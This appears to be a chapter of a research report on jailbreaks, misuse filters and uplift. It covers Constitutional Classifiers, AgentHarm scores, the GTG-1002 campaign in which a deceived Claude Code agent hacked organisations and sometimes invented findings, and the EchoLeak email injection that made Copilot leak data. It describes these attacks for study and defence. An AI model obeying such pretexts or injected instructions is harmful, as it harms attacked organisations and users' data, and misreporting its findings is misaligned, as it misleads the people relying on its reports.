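The attacker needs access to the model, and the model must comply and answer correctly. The attacker also needs enough skill and equipment to use the answer. Finally, the answer must give them more than they could have got from a search engine, a textbook or another model, a gain researchers call uplift. Researchers test these conditions with different kinds of evidence.

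| Condition | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| The attacker can reach the model | Who can get an account, and what checks they face |
| The model complies and no filter blocks the answer | Attack success rates |
| The answer is correct | Accuracy under a jailbreak, on questions with known answers |
| This person can use the answer | Trials in which people carry out the task |
| The answer adds to what they already had | A control group, or a comparison with other tools and models |

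The last condition mattered most in an incident in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

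When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the bypass worked and the answers were correct, but an attacker would have gained nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

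Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find out about the jailbreak. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

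A rating like this depends on what else is available. If several companies' models are equally dangerous, a jailbreak of any one of them may score low, even though the models together have made attacks easier. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak, but it doesn't measure the total risk from AI.

### Measuring capability with the safeguards off

To estimate how much a jailbreak might help an attacker, a developer has to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Tests of the released version would count refusals and blocked answers as failures, as happened in one of OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. The released version's safeguards may also fail later. Developers therefore run many of their tests on a helpful-only model with the filters off.

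Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on their testing. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement.

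Experts probing the model for dangerous uses and participants in uplift trials worked with a helpful-only version from earlier in training. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests that were unlikely to trigger refusals. It didn't directly compare the two versions, but it expects their dangerous capabilities to be similar. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, but testing a helpful-only model evidently doesn't fully separate capability from willingness.

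Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

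The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

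That result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. All six had the model, so the gain over working without it was estimated by graders, not measured. A separate chemistry trial did have a control group, but only three chemists were in it. When five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, all of the plans turned out to have critical gaps. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so these exercises show what experts think of answers on paper, not whether the designs would work.

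### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

In Anthropic's threat model for chemical and biological weapons, the most worrying attacks are universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and produces detailed, specific answers, which in effect leaves the model without safeguards.

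They reason that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs specific help with most of them because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a technical procedure. The help also has to be reliable, since a non-expert usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in five meets none of these needs very well.

The more steps a process has, the less likely a jailbreak is to get detailed answers for all of them. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a jailbreak gets the detailed answer each step requires 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 95% per step, it would be about 60%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also allows for partial answers, and call it illustrative. The real chances are probably higher than 0.6%, since an attacker can retry,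 switch jailbreaks or look up some of the steps elsewhere.

Anthropic applied this threat model when it introduced stricter protections in May 2025. It said they did not aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal, or to keep users from getting single facts that are commonly available. A journalist who gets one forbidden answer from such a system therefore hasn't necessarily shown that it fails at its purpose.

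The focus on universality suits weapons better than hacking, where an attacker may need only one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's draft scale therefore allows a higher rating for a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it produces one sufficiently dangerous finding.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. In the 2025 version, one language model checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the guarded model generates it. Either can block the exchange.

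Sharma and colleagues trained these filters from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while help with acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A helpful-only model wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent further attacks, and added harmless text so that the filters would learn what to let through. They can cover a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples.

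The filter on the answer can't wait for the end, because users see the text as it appears. After each token $t$, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far, and the system stops the answer once

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{tokens } 1 \text{ to } t) > \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless answers.

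Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained more than five answers with the full detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

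The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, though, and refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, including kinds of attack it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the same model without filters.

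These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which nobody could have deployed. The practical version faced a fixed set of attacks, so the 95% figure probably overstates how well it would have held up against the same people, who could adapt their attacks to it.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers could get past filters that read the question and answer separately by spreading a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting an answer that only made sense alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This took about 50% more compute, so they added a filter in front that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

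In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own activations:

$$p_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t + b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The probe resembles the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues measured. It adds almost no computation because the model already computes those activations. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a separate language model also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

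Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design to get answers to eight target questions. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the older design.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
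| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computing is large and fairly certain. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computing. The gain in robustness is harder to judge. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in about 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand, which is less than half the older design's rate. But the final system had only one break, which is too few to show that it is more robust than the other two newer designs. The payments and questions also changed between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

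No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak in a given number of hours therefore depends a lot on who the testers are.

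The probe may also share some of the guarded model's mistakes. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, some disguised requests produced activations close to those for harmless prompts. If a disguise has this effect on the guarded model, the probe might give the exchange a low score, and the second filter would never read it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate filter tend to make different errors, which helps when both read an exchange.

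### What changes when an attack gets past a filter

In the notation used earlier, an attack that gets past a filter changes F but may leave W, the model's willingness, unchanged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a vetted user of Mythos 5 may get a willing answer to a biology question that Fable 5's filters would block. Someone who gets that question past the filters hasn't made the model more willing.

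Microsoft's description of jailbreaks fits a pure filter bypass only if "willing" refers to the whole product. Under the definition used here, such a bypass isn't a jailbreak, because it doesn't get the model to do anything it was trained or told to refuse. Anthropic, however, uses "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including its filters.

Many attacks must get past both the model's training and the filters. Sharma and colleagues compared these defences on a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The filters accounted for nearly all of the reduction, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training because participants had written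 the prompts to get past filters, often by softening the question so much that even a helpful-only model gave nothing harmful.

A filter can also fail because of the software around it. In one case, an output filter correctly flagged harmful text, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens of the answer. The bounty report on this fault had at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

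Because a filter is separate from the model, a developer can fix it without retraining the model. Less than three weeks after the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Fable 5's filters were already set to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that an attack slightly past the filters usually reaches only requests in that margin. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal.

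### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether people can use a model's answers. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

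The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off, and it involved no jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues identify them as the companies' ordinary frontier models of the time, so refusal training was presumably still in place. Refusals probably didn't matter much, since the tasks were harmless and the filters were off. The trial therefore tests whether novices could use the models' answers and whether the models helped them more than the internet alone, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks or filters.

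The main measure was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. More people succeeded at growing cells with models (68.8%) than without (55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Completion rates were also higher with models at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

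Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers had planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore good evidence against mid-2025 models having a dramatic effect on novices, but not evidence that they had no effect.

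Participants' records suggest that incorrect answers were part of the problem. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants who used the models more didn't do better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can't easily convey.

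On tasks done at a computer, novices gained much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Together, the two studies suggest that for novices in 2025, getting models to comply was a small obstacle, and that much of the difficulty was in turning answers into laboratory work.

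Neither study is a reliable guide to current models or more skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make a real attempt harder.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

An attacker may not need to get past any safeguard. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes splitting harmful tasks between two models. A strong, well-behaved model did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without good safeguards did the easy but malicious parts. Together they produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model never produced anything malicious, so its willingness, permissions and filters all stayed as its developer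 intended.

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that someone can work out a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, because facts build on one another and most have legitimate uses. They say that robustness to jailbreaks therefore gives "a false sense of safety", and that developers should measure how much a set of answers helps an attacker infer a forbidden one.

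This seems right as a criticism of judging safety by jailbreaks alone. How much it matters depends on who splits up the task. An attacker has to know which harmless questions to ask and how to combine the answers correctly. That takes some of the expertise that a novice lacks, though another model could supply part of it. The approach also works only where the difficult parts of a task look harmless.

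When an attack is split across several conversations, one proposed defence is to track requests across all of them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. Requests for a cover letter or help with an interview question look ordinary, so the provider had to compare requests from many users to detect the scheme. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when nothing links the requests to one person, none of ten such defences stopped these attacks without refusing too many legitimate requests.

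Developers can also block a whole subject instead of judging each request's intent. Fable 5's new biology filters work roughly this way. They restrict advanced research capabilities for everyone, though Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers access through Mythos 5. This makes it harder to collect harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous project, but many ordinary scientists lose access too. Glukhov and colleagues predicted that any proper defence would make models less useful to legitimate users.

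A developer can also accept that some misuse will get through and estimate whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets one out for an AI assistant. The developer estimates the risk if it doesn't deploy the assistant, the risk if it deploys it without safeguards, and how much the safeguards reduce that second figure. The result is

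$$\text{uplift} = R_{\text{deployed with safeguards}} - R_{\text{not deployed}}$$

Suppose the expected damage is $10 million a year without the assistant, $30 million with an unguarded one and $12 million with a guarded one. The safeguards prevent $18 million of expected damage a year, but deploying the guarded assistant still adds $2 million. Red-teaming helps estimate the damage with the guarded assistant because it measures how long attackers need to find a way past the safeguards, and some will give up before they do. That time can overstate the protection, because an attack only has to be found once. The one serious break of the newest Constitutional Classifiers took 30 hours to find, but someone who read about it online could use it almost immediately, until the developer fixed it.

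None of these figures can be known precisely, and for rare catastrophes they may be little better than guesses. The method at least makes the developer compare what attackers could do with the deployed model to what they could do without it. It can also cover combined requests, but only if the developer includes them when estimating the risk. A safety case that relied only on the time needed to find a jailbreak would leave out attackers who never look for one.

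## A jailbroken coding agent in a hacking campaign

Most of the misuse described so far depends on a person acting on what a model writes. An agent can take some of those actions itself, using tools its user has connected. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which its own coding agent did much of the hacking. The company attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

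### What the agent did and what people did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The operators used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. They built a software framework around it that split each attack into tasks, handed the tasks to several instances of Claude and kept track of the results between sessions. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing network security. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many such programs.

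A person chose a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and checked that the code worked. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to break in. Inside a network, Claude collected credentials, worked out what each one opened, searched databases and sorted the data by its intelligence value. People approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

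Anthropic's original report lists downloading the stolen data as one of Claude's own actions, while Guru and colleagues write that a person directed the final transfer. The two accounts may be describing different victims.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It originally gave Claude's peak speed in the announcement as thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than a person could work.

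Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nobody has reported how often Claude makes the same mistakes in an authorised security test, so these errors don't show that the jailbreak made it less reliable.

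### How the operators got Claude to take part

The operators falsely presented the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. They also split it into small technical tasks that each looked innocent, so no instance of Claude was given the whole plan. Anthropic calls this jailbreaking. The false purpose fits this report's definition of a jailbreak, since it got Claude to do something it would otherwise have refused. Splitting the work is closer to the method of Jones and colleagues, who gave a well-behaved model only the harmless parts of a harmful task.

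The attackers seem more likely to have deceived Claude than to have suppressed its refusal, although Anthropic published no measurements of Claude's internal states. This deception is hard to detect from the text alone, because a professional security tester runs the same scans with the same programs. The tester's work is legal because the network's owner has agreed to it. A user can claim to have that agreement, but the model usually cannot check.

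Someone outside the conversation can check whether a user is a defender, though. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends higher-risk security work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme for defenders. This moves part of the decision from the model's willingness (W) to what the surrounding system permits (P), so lying to the model doesn't help someone the programme hasn't verified.

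In the 2025 campaign, the sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the operators. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It also found signs that the group had given other teams access to some networks, and banning Claude accounts does not remove that access.

### What outsiders doubted

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* includes several objections to Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products can detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks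 but said that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, replied that the company shares such traces privately with firms and research labs. He conceded much of the point about autonomy, saying that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90% figure refers to tactical work, so it probably excludes building the framework.

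SC Media estimates a success rate of roughly 10 to 17%, based on "a handful" of 30 targets, and says this could reflect either good defences or a weak method of attack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was strange for Chinese state hackers to use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in-house. She suspects that they wanted people to notice. The Stack quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of publishing "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His accusation doesn't include a different account of what happened.

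Easterly's objection is the most serious one for estimating uplift. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. But there was no comparison group attacking similar targets with ordinary automation, and Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how it arrived at the number. The campaign therefore probably shows a large saving in labour, though the size is uncertain. It doesn't show a new kind of attack, and Graham said that Anthropic had seen no novel methods.

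Whether Claude did 90% of the work or 50% matters much less for Microsoft's claim about jailbreaks. That claim would be hard to defend if people with ordinary access got Claude to help them break into other organisations even a few times. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of this, since it holds the logs and published few details that anyone else could check. Still, Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented successful break-ins that reflect badly on its own product.

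### Whose systems the attackers controlled

Graham testified under oath at a December 2025 hearing that the group had not compromised Claude's code or infiltrated Anthropic's labs (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Neither of Anthropic's 2025 accounts describes any access to other customers' data. The operators used the service much as any customer would, though for a forbidden purpose.

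Microsoft's denial is about the AI system the attacker is using. The campaign involved three sets of computers, and the jailbreak had different consequences for each.

| Whose systems | Access before the campaign | What the operators gained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its other customers | None | No access reported |
| The operators themselves | Full | A willing agent to run tools they already had |
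| The targets | None | Credentials, data and lasting access, in a handful of cases |

The operators didn't need the model's permission to use their own machine, and they could have run every program on it by hand. The jailbreak changed Claude's willingness to run those programs against other people's networks, and Claude had enough skill to get into some of those networks.

The earlier notation treats permission as fixed while the model works. In a long attack it can grow, so it helps to treat it as a list. Let $P_t$ be everything the agent can reach at step $t$, and let $G_t$ be whatever it can newly reach because of what it found at that step. Then

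$$P_{t+1} = P_t \cup G_t$$

Suppose an agent can at first reach only a company's public website. It finds a flaw there that lets it into an internal server, where somebody has left the password to a customer database. The list now has three entries, although neither Anthropic nor the company being attacked has knowingly granted anything. Permission here means what the computers allow, which may differ greatly from what their owner has agreed to. If the agent had refused the first step, it would never have found the password. A jailbreak that initially changes only W can therefore lead to a change in P on someone else's system, if the model is skilled enough and the system has a weakness.

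This complicates Microsoft's qualification about the user's credentials. Unlike an assistant that works only under Dana's login, GTG-1002's agent acquired other people's credentials as it went, so the operators' own rights did not limit which systems it could access.

Microsoft's sentence is still literally true, because it covers only the host system. But a reader could easily mistake "no takeover" and "no exfiltration" for a general reassurance about jailbreaks. In this campaign, the operators took over parts of the victims' systems and stole data from them. A company that gives its customers a capable agent has to consider what those customers might do to third parties, even if it isolates every customer's data perfectly.

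### Jailbroken agents in a controlled test

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that lets researchers compare the same agent's behaviour with and without a jailbreak, which an incident can't show. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variations bring the total to 440. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. Each task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a particular order because one step depends on the result of another.

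The tools are fake. The "dark web search" returns a prepared list, and no email leaves the computer. This makes the test safe and cheap to run, but easier than real crime. Every model gets the tools it needs, so a jailbreak doesn't change its permissions.

Most of the grading uses fixed checks written by people. For the passport task, they test whether the agent called all the right tools in the right order and wrote to the correct address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit, and a refusal usually scores zero. As in StrongREJECT, which Souly also worked on, a jailbreak that leaves a model willing but incompetent gets a low score.

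The researchers adapted a single jailbreak template from earlier work on chatbots and used it on every model, with one attempt per task. The table gives the average score on the harmful tasks and the share of tasks refused.

| Model | Score, asked directly | Score, jailbroken | Refused, asked directly | Refused, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
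| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

To see whether the jailbroken agents had lost any skill, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each task, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. The jailbroken Claude scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, against 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% against 89.9%, a relative loss of about 6%. Mistral Large 2 is another check because it refused almost nothing even without the jailbreak template, and adding the template lowered its score by about 2% of the original value.

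These losses are far smaller than the 40% in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test of agents. AgentHarm's tasks were short and its template was in ordinary language, while most of the attacks in the later test required the agent to keep working in a cipher. GTG-1002's methods were closer to AgentHarm's in this respect, since Claude could reason about its tasks in plain language. AgentHarm's comparison is inexact because a harmless counterpart may be slightly easier or harder than the original, and leaving out refused tasks changes which tasks are compared.

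AgentHarm's refusal rates don't describe current agents, because all the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. None of its tasks is as hard as breaking into a company, and the researchers stress that the tasks test only basic skills, such as passing the result of one tool to the next.

### Refusing in a chat and refusing as an agent

Some agents in AgentHarm complied with malicious requests without a jailbreak. GPT-4o mini refused only 22% of the openly malicious tasks when asked directly, and scored 62.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training, which developers had mostly aimed at chat, may not fully carry over to agents. This would be another case of mismatched generalization, with a request for a tool call as the unfamiliar format. The scores alone don't establish this explanation. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the tasks, but it may have had little refusal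 training of any kind, and Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3% in the same format.

There is better evidence that the way an agent calls tools can weaken refusal. Some providers let developers force a model to call a tool, and doing so reduced refusals in most of the models with this option. The researchers attribute this to the answer starting with a tool call, which makes it look as if the model has already agreed. This effect would be expected from Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

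Refusal can also come too late. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to check every message for refusals because some agents declined only after running several tools. An agent that stops halfway may already have sent an email, whereas a chat model that stops halfway leaves an incomplete answer.

Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests helped in some cases. Under the template, it cut GPT-4o's score from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral's barely changed. Nobody had designed the template to overcome that instruction, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The instruction is also useful only when someone other than the attacker writes it. The operators of GTG-1002 built the software around Claude themselves and had no reason to add it.

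### Cases since 2025

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69% had Claude develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, as GTG-1002 did.

The study compares the accounts using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. The campaign stood out for its framework, which let Claude carry out one stage after another. The operators supplied that framework, so the jailbreak alone doesn't explain what the agent achieved.

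Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is limited evidence of a trend because Anthropic designed the risk score, Claude graded part of it, and the sample contains only accounts that the company caught and had enough information about. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

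Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who used agents in similar ways between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

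The hackers in these cases also harmed third parties, as GTG-1002 did, but the cases are less useful as evidence about jailbreaks because Anthropic doesn't explain how the hackers overcame Claude's refusals or how often it refused. Anthropic also warns against treating Claude's autonomy as a measure of damage. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

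Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. Those safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the attackers may have found the older models good enough. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

Several of the later attackers lacked the legitimate access to Claude that Microsoft's argument assumes. They used stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Some criminals found keys while robbing a company and switched their attacks to them, so that the company paid for the computing and the activity appeared under its name.

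Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers' systems and never compromised Anthropic's own systems. A jailbreak doesn't expose a key stored on another company's server, so Microsoft's claim about the host system still holds. But if a jailbroken agent helps break into that server, the third party it harms may be another customer of the same AI company.

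## A flaw that let outsiders take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot

The operators of GTG-1002 instructed Claude directly as its users, but an attacker without an account can put instructions in text that someone else's assistant will read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that instructions in a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, pass the recipient's data to the sender. They named the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June 2025. It is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

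### How a stranger's email became an instruction

The language model behind Copilot, GPT-4 at the time, was not trained on any particular company's internal documents. When an employee asks a question, ordinary software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

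The search covers only what that employee is allowed to read. This is the safer set-up from the salary example, where the assistant used Dana's own credentials, but EchoLeak still worked.

Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches employees' mailboxes. The researchers' email was plain text that looked like normal business and contained instructions. They wrote it to match a range of common workplace questions, so that the search was likely to pick it up. When the employee later asked about one of those subjects, the prompt contained the question, the company's documents and the email's instructions in a single block of text.

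The model followed the outsider's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in the prompt and wrote an answer that made the employee's software send a request containing that information to an outside server.

Security researchers call an attack like this zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the victim does have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume the victim is an employee who asks Copilot about work at least occasionally.

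According to Ravia, the attacker could take anything in the model's context, which meant the chat history, whatever the search had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. This did not include everything the employee could open. If she asked about holiday rules, the search would mostly fetch documents about holidays, so an attacker who wanted the papers on a merger would have to wait until she asked about the merger. The email stayed in the mailbox, so the attacker could wait without any further effort.

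### Severity, repair and known damage

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity (critical) and NIST scored it 7.5 (high), according to the flaw's record on GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both judged that the attacker needs no account, that the victim needs to do nothing unusual and that the loss of confidentiality is serious. The scores differ only because Microsoft, unlike NIST, also judged that the attacker could alter some information and that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component to something under separate security control. Microsoft therefore rated the flaw as crossing a security boundary, which it had said a jailbreak like Skeleton Key does not do.

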